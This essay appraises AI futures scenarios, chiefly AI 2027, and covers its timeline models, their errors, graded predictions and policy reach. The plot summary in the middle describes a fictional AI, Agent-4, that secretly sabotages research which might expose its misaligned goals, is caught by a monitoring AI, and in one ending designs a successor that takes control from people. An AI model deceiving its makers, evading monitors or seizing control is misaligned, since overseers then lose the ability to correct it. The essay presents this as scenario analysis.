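In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, the behavioural scientists Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose a way to test the predictions in stories. Researchers would simulate a technology that does not yet exist, place people in controlled versions of that future, and measure what they think and do. The simplest simulations are written descriptions. Others use pictures, mock apps or virtual reality, and the most elaborate are whole environments, such as habitats where volunteers live as if on Mars.

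Their main example is their own work on self-driving cars. In early studies, participants read about an unavoidable accident in which the car had to choose whom to spare. As citizens, they wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as consumers they preferred cars that put passengers first. The researchers then built the Moral Machine, a website that varied who was in danger. Nautilus' *How science fiction can save us* gives examples such as passengers against pedestrians, or elderly people against children. The site collected more than 40 million decisions, and because it varied several features at once, the researchers could estimate how people traded one against another. A novelist could have imagined a buyer who wants other people's cars to save the most lives but their own to protect its passengers, and the experiments showed that this conflict was common.

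Other researchers have measured behaviour more directly. Some gave people a robot boss controlled by a hidden experimenter, and found that people obeyed it. In repeated games where both sides gain from cooperating, people cooperated less with cooperative machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. These results became more relevant once companies began using software agents to deal with customers.

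Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses. People today may not behave as future users will, because people are bad at predicting their own feelings even in familiar situations. The real technology may also turn out differently. About 20 years ago, surveys asked how comfortable people were using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but the field did not develop in that direction. Society can also change. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made people more willing to accept care robots. More realistic simulations address only the first weakness, and may lead participants towards the experimenters' own vision of the future.

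They therefore recommend studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes, effects that appear quickly, and moderate changes. For AI, this means studying narrow uses such as medical triage instead of the transformation of civilisation. They also warn that decision-makers may fixate on precise figures that are very uncertain. They report no case in which researchers compared behaviour in a simulation with behaviour after the technology arrived. This comparison is becoming possible for self-driving cars, since driverless taxis were operating in San Francisco by 2024.

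### Could simulations test prototypes?

The hospital group could use this method to examine Dr Osei's decision. Radiologists would read scans at a mock workstation while a hidden experimenter supplied the software's reports, including some deliberate errors. Half of the radiologists, chosen at random, would work under the contract in the story, in which the supplier pays nothing if a doctor wrongly overrules the software. The other half would work under a contract in which the supplier shared the cost of that mistake. If the first half corrected far fewer of the software's errors, the hospital group would have a good reason to renegotiate that clause, whether or not the rest of the story was likely.

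This would test a claim in the story but not whether writing stories is a good way to find such claims. To test that, researchers could ask some groups to write prototypes and others to build matrices, then have each group predict how doctors would behave. They could test all the predictions in the same simulation and count both the correct and the incorrect ones. If the story-writers made more predictions that were both surprising and correct, that would be the first real evidence that prototyping produces better ideas.

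Even this comparison would favour predictions that can be tested in a day in a laboratory. It could test whether a contract discourages doctors from overruling software, but not whether they lose their skill after two years without practice, or whether one supplier takes over the market. Those slower changes matter more to the hospital's original decision about how many radiologists to train.

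## Scenarios of advanced AI put to the test

No laboratory can simulate how capable AI will be in five years or who will control it. People who want governments to prepare for the possibilities have tried three different designs: a set of contrasting futures, a role-playing game and a single story with dated events.

### A set, a game and a dated story

In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, drew up five scenarios for AI in 2030. It started from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In "AI Disappoints", the technology has moved only a little beyond the generative AI of 2023. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", one system may be so capable that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses. Godet could object that five scenarios leave out most combinations of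 outcomes. But a minister can use them to check whether any proposed policy would still make sense if, for example, AI disappointed.

In the game Intelligence Rising, players lead rival governments and technology companies through years of simulated AI progress. Facilitators who had run 43 games reported that races between players were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. A game's designers do not have to guess how a leader would react to a rival, because they can observe a player in that role. However, players may race because they were cast as rivals, and they can use only the technologies and moves the designers included.

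In 2024 RAND, where Kahn first used scenarios, was involved in similar exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, reports that participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Organisers who specify neither may learn more about participants' assumptions than about the policies.

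The third design is less varied but more precise. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI could surpass people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027.

| Design | What its makers fix | What varies | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK scenarios for 2030 | The year and the five uncertainties | The answers | Very little, unless AI in 2030 resembles none of the five |
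| Intelligence Rising | The roles, rules and technologies | The players' choices | Nothing directly, since each game has its own outcome |
| AI 2027 | Dates, figures and events up to October 2027 | One decision and what follows from it | Any missed date or figure |

### How the team wrote AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team of five. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded the complete draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. Unlike planners in the Shell tradition, they aimed for predictive accuracy.

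Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but he also got many things wrong. This record is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because readers would have paid less attention to a second scenario if the first had failed.

In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI system to help build the next. The speeds below are for OpenBrain's progress on algorithms, relative to what its researchers would achieve without AI.

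| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Speed of progress on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

China steals Agent-2 and stays about two months behind. Agent-4 has not adopted the goals its makers tried to give it, and it secretly sabotages research that might expose this. Agent-3, which monitors it, detects signs of the sabotage, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo about them. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

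In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4, and people lose control. The team wrote this ending first because it seemed the most plausible. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending from the same starting point, following the course they thought most likely to leave people in control. They do not recommend either ending as a plan.

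### The models behind the date

The key date is March 2027, when OpenBrain gets a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) use two methods to estimate when this will happen.

The first extends a trend measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025 the best system could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 working months, while Lifland thought it would need a horizon of 10 years.

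Some simple arithmetic shows what the result depends on. It takes about 10 doublings to get from 15 minutes to 1.5 working months (about 250 hours), and about 16 to get to 10 years. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, Jurkovic's level arrives at the end of 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2031. But both forecasters gave a probability of 40% or more to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The dates then become August 2027 and spring 2028. On this curve all future doublings together take only

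4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so AI could do tasks of any length, even a million years, by the end of 2028. This is the most serious weakness of the first model. The choice of curve matters more than the level of skill required, and there was little evidence for it. Lifland and Jurkovic pointed to a recent speed-up, but noted that it rested on few data points. They also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks may be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

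The second model predicts when AI will reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close the gaps between that benchmark and real work. Three sets of forecasters, one of them from the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimated the gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
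| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialist skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The totals are approximate because medians do not add up exactly. But the table still shows readers where the forecasters disagree, which is what Godet wanted formal methods to do. Over a third of the difference between Lifland's and FutureSearch's forecasts comes from the single question of how hard it is for AI to work when nobody supplies tests or detailed instructions.

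The model then shortens the gaps because AI speeds up its own development, but the code for this step contained a mistake. If AI sped up progress 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end, the model should have used about 1.9 times at the halfway point, but it used about 3.1. Lifland and Jurkovic say the mistake changed the model's median date by about nine months. Lifland also revised both models in May 2025 after feedback, which moved their medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030.

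FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* makes the broader criticism that a forecaster working within a model finds it hard to consider every factor, such as real engineers' need to set priorities and communicate with teammates. All the forecasters adjusted for factors outside the models, such as politics and the economy. Their final medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

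### The case against the story

These medians are all later than 2027. In the online exchange *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic calls the title very odd for this reason and fears that events will discredit the warning just before people need it. A member of the team replies that 2027 was roughly the modal year, or single most likely year, for each forecaster. The reply is statistically fair, but the danger remains because few readers of the title will realise that the most likely year can still have an 80% chance of being wrong.

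The other objection to the plot, which Sarma and colleagues report from sceptics, is that a string of individually plausible steps can make an implausible whole. Suppose that six events each have a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened: China concentrates its AI research in one project, steals Agent-2, and stays close behind; Agent-4 turns against its makers; its monitor notices; and someone leaks the memo. The chance of all six is then about 12%, not counting the committee's vote. As with Dr Osei's story, readers may overlook this because of the detail.

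Lifland accepts this trade-off. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), he says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a future in detail is valuable even if that future is unlikely. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the work made them notice questions they had not considered. This is a good defence of writing such a story, but it is less informative about how the story affects people who only read it.

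### Grading the first year

The story's dates made it possible to check. In February 2026 the team's organisation published AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. If the story allows six months for a change and it actually takes ten, for example, the pace is 60%. Some of the results were:

| Measure | In the story | What happened |
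|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the pace in the story. Averaging the 15 quantitative predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which therefore dominates the result. AI Futures Project instead grouped the predictions by category first, which gives 58% to 66%. This seems the better method, although it makes the scenario look less accurate. At 65% of the pace, the story's 2027 events would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

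A forecast's grade can depend heavily on what counts as the prediction. METR's time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace of a typical path from the team's model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the graph the team had originally published, which contained an error. A critic could reasonably grade the forecast against the graph, because that is what readers saw.

AI Futures Project judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but these predictions are weaker evidence. It admits that the description of how companies train their models was already true when the story was published. A reader also objected that the story has companies updating their models "frequently" without defining the word, so almost any schedule would fit.

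The team was grading its own work, so outside assessments are useful. In spring 2026, one independent tracker rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. It rated only four as behind, but the other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. It also found that risks were arriving earlier than in the story, while most capabilities were arriving later.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) also found many parallels. In the story, OpenBrain's system becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and the company keeps a later, more dangerous system to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic had not trained the model separately for this, and gave only about 40 organisations access to it. These events closely match the story but happened earlier than they do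 there.

Other parallels are looser. In the story, the US government considers using the Defense Production Act to take computing power from trailing companies, whereas the Pentagon actually threatened to use it to make Anthropic remove safeguards. The government contract in the story leads to employees who sympathise with AI safety being sidelined, while the real government blacklisted a whole company until a judge blocked the order. Someone who looks for resemblances in a long story will find some, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it is hard to score a story for accuracy.

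### How the forecasts moved

The team moved its forecasts later, then earlier. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder had moved later to late 2029 by January 2026, and Lifland's to early 2032. In April 2026 both forecasters moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, partly because METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had expected. The FutureSearch forecaster who wrote the assessment moved from 2032 to 2031.

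In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that reality was moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. The estimate had risen since February partly because they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which reality had lagged badly. They also recorded clear misses. In the story's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", China merges its AI projects into one, but there was no sign that this had happened. The largest error was on how much the public would care about AI, at least according to the survey they had chosen.

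Their forecasts became slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that three ways of estimating the date, based on coding speed, company revenue and METR's time horizon, gave him nearly the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs for all three and run them through the same larger model, so they were not very independent. The three forecasters admit that they may have been biased towards their existing views. Halstead did not fully trust the model, so he lowered its estimate of the chance that AI would automate coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

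### AI 2027 and Godet's five conditions

Relevance depends on the reader. The plot centres on whether to keep using a system that may be working against its makers, a choice that a government or an AI company might face. The scenario is nearly useless to the hospital group because it does not cover medical liability or how many companies supply radiology software.

The story is unusually coherent for fiction, because many of its figures can be checked against one another. In June 2027, for example, algorithms improve 10 times as fast as they would without AI, while computing power grows at its normal rate. Algorithms and computing power each normally account for about half of progress, so overall progress should be about (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 times as fast, which is close to the story's figure of about five. The story matches its models less well. One published graph was wrong, and in most of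 the forecasts the superhuman coder arrives later than in the story.

AI 2027 also meets the condition of likelihood, if likelihood means plausibility, and the first year and a half has made it more plausible. The scenario is still not probable, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say that progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than they describe.

The scenario is clearly important, because governments would have to rethink their defence, employment and research policies if even the first half of its plot came true.

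The greatest strength of *AI 2027* is its transparency. It comes with research supplements on subjects such as computing power and timelines, and the team published code, so outsiders could test the assumptions. It is also readable, which Godet would appreciate. The plot is harder to trace than the numbers, because readers cannot see which events came from the tabletop exercises, which from experts and which from the team's judgement.

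Overall, AI 2027 meets Godet's conditions better than his low opinion of fiction would suggest. But the conditions apply to one scenario at a time, and AI 2027's main weakness is that there are almost no other scenarios alongside it.

### What one storyline leaves out

The two endings of AI 2027 are not a scenario set in the usual sense, because they share every event up to October 2027, including rapid progress, a close race with China and a treacherous Agent-4. An official could not use them to test whether a policy would work if AI progress slowed, if several American companies stayed level with each other, or if the systems did what their makers wanted. The UK's five scenarios cover at least the first of these cases. A policy that suits both endings, such as buying huge amounts of computing power for safety research, could waste money if AI fell short of expectations.

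A single storyline also affects how people learn from events. Kokotajlo compares reality with the story, then speeds up or slows down the rest of the story to match. He also checks whether events are heading somewhere else entirely, but an average pace can hide this. If risks come early, capabilities come late and China hardly appears, no single speed fits all three. Writing a different story may then be better than slowing down the old one.

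The team seems aware of this. They explored other branches while writing, offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and in July 2026 published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which they call the least bad plan they know of. In Julien and colleagues' terms, they had moved from an exploratory scenario towards a normative one.

Dated detail is still useful. Nobody could calculate a pace for "AI Disappoints" or "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", because the UK scenarios describe conditions in 2030 and include few figures for the years before. A government could easily combine the two designs by keeping five contrasting scenarios and giving each a dozen dated predictions for the next two years. Officials would then learn which future was coming closer and how fast.

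### Who read it and what they decided

AI 2027 reached influential people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended it, while noting that nobody can know the future. Vice-President J. D. Vance told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 to a US Senate subcommittee that covers disaster management.

None of this shows that anyone made a better decision. Senators hear from many witnesses, and Kokotajlo might have been invited because of his career at OpenAI even without the story. Evidence of a better decision would have to link a particular change to a particular point in the scenario.

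An official could still act on some points in the story without believing its dates. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment. The institute therefore knows nothing about the most dangerous systems, which OpenBrain uses internally. A government that rewrote its agreements to cover internal use would have gained something from the story, much as the hospital group did when it questioned its contract after reading about Dr Osei. There seems to be no public record of a government doing so because of AI 2027.

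### Forecasts that change what they describe

A scenario that reaches powerful people can alter the events it describes. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip makers came to treat it as a timetable they had to meet, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of AGI could work the same way. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring AGI sooner, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent.

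AI 2027 could speed up AI development or slow it down. Its team meant to start a debate about how to reach a good future. But in the plot, OpenBrain's leaders refuse to pause because China is two months behind, and a reader in Washington could take this as a reason to go faster. If the warning instead persuaded governments to slow AI down, the predictions would fail and the story would look wrong.

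The grading cannot distinguish a bad forecast from a successful warning. Since August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have partly addressed this problem by forecasting what will happen if AI develops as fast as technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to refute, because if AI arrives later than forecast, people will have to argue about whether technology or politics caused the delay.

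Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one date. They say officials should prepare for futures that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with, as defence planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. Forecasts are more useful for this when they are conditional, for example when they show how timelines would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening cannot judge whether a policy would change that chance.

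They also want governments to set triggers for reassessment. If AI could complete software projects of several weeks alone, or if it automated more than half of AI research, officials should revise any plan that assumes advanced AI is far off. Yet the same review warns against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, without a dramatic change of policy. The two recommendations are consistent only if a trigger starts a reassessment and leaves the response open. Even then, officials can easily ignore a trigger unless someone has to report on it by a fixed date.

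This advice resembles what scenario planners have long said about early signs, and Sarma and colleagues do not test whether it improves decisions. Language models drafted most of the text. The RAND researchers checked it and corrected errors, including wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist.

### Who takes part

The people in these scenarios of advanced AI are mostly presidents, executives and researchers, and so are most of the people who comment on them. Computing researchers have used scenarios to hear from others. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery for work published from 2015 to January 2025. Of 555 records, 59 were full papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. The papers had five main aims:

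| Main aim | Papers |
|---|---|
| Find out what the people affected need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine their own futures with technology | 12 |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore how people see a new technology before its launch | 5 |

AI was the main subject of 21 papers, all but one published in 2022 or later. Non-experts helped write or evaluate the scenarios in 64% of the 59 papers, but their power was often limited. In 21 papers, they or other participants only gave feedback or chose between options. In 13, they could alter what the researchers had written, and in 17 they helped create the scenarios but didn't have equal authority. Only five papers gave participants control over the outcome, including one in which indigenous people in Namibia and Angola discussed the technology they wanted while walking through their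 communities. The remaining three papers involved only the researchers.

Barnett and colleagues find that computing researchers mostly use scenarios to improve a technology, and see room for more work on regulation and policy. In one exception, researchers used a language model to write scenarios exploring the effects of a rule in the EU's AI Act. Only one other paper used scenarios written by a language model. The review covers a single library and leaves out short papers, so it probably misses policy work published elsewhere. It also counts researchers' aims rather than their results, so it cannot show whether the 22 papers on people's needs changed any product.

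The two kinds of work could be useful to each other. AI 2027 barely mentions patients, although in its scenario AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 by October 2027. If patients and radiographers wrote scenarios of the same months set in a hospital, they would probably think of consequences that the five forecasters missed, though they might not improve the forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive.
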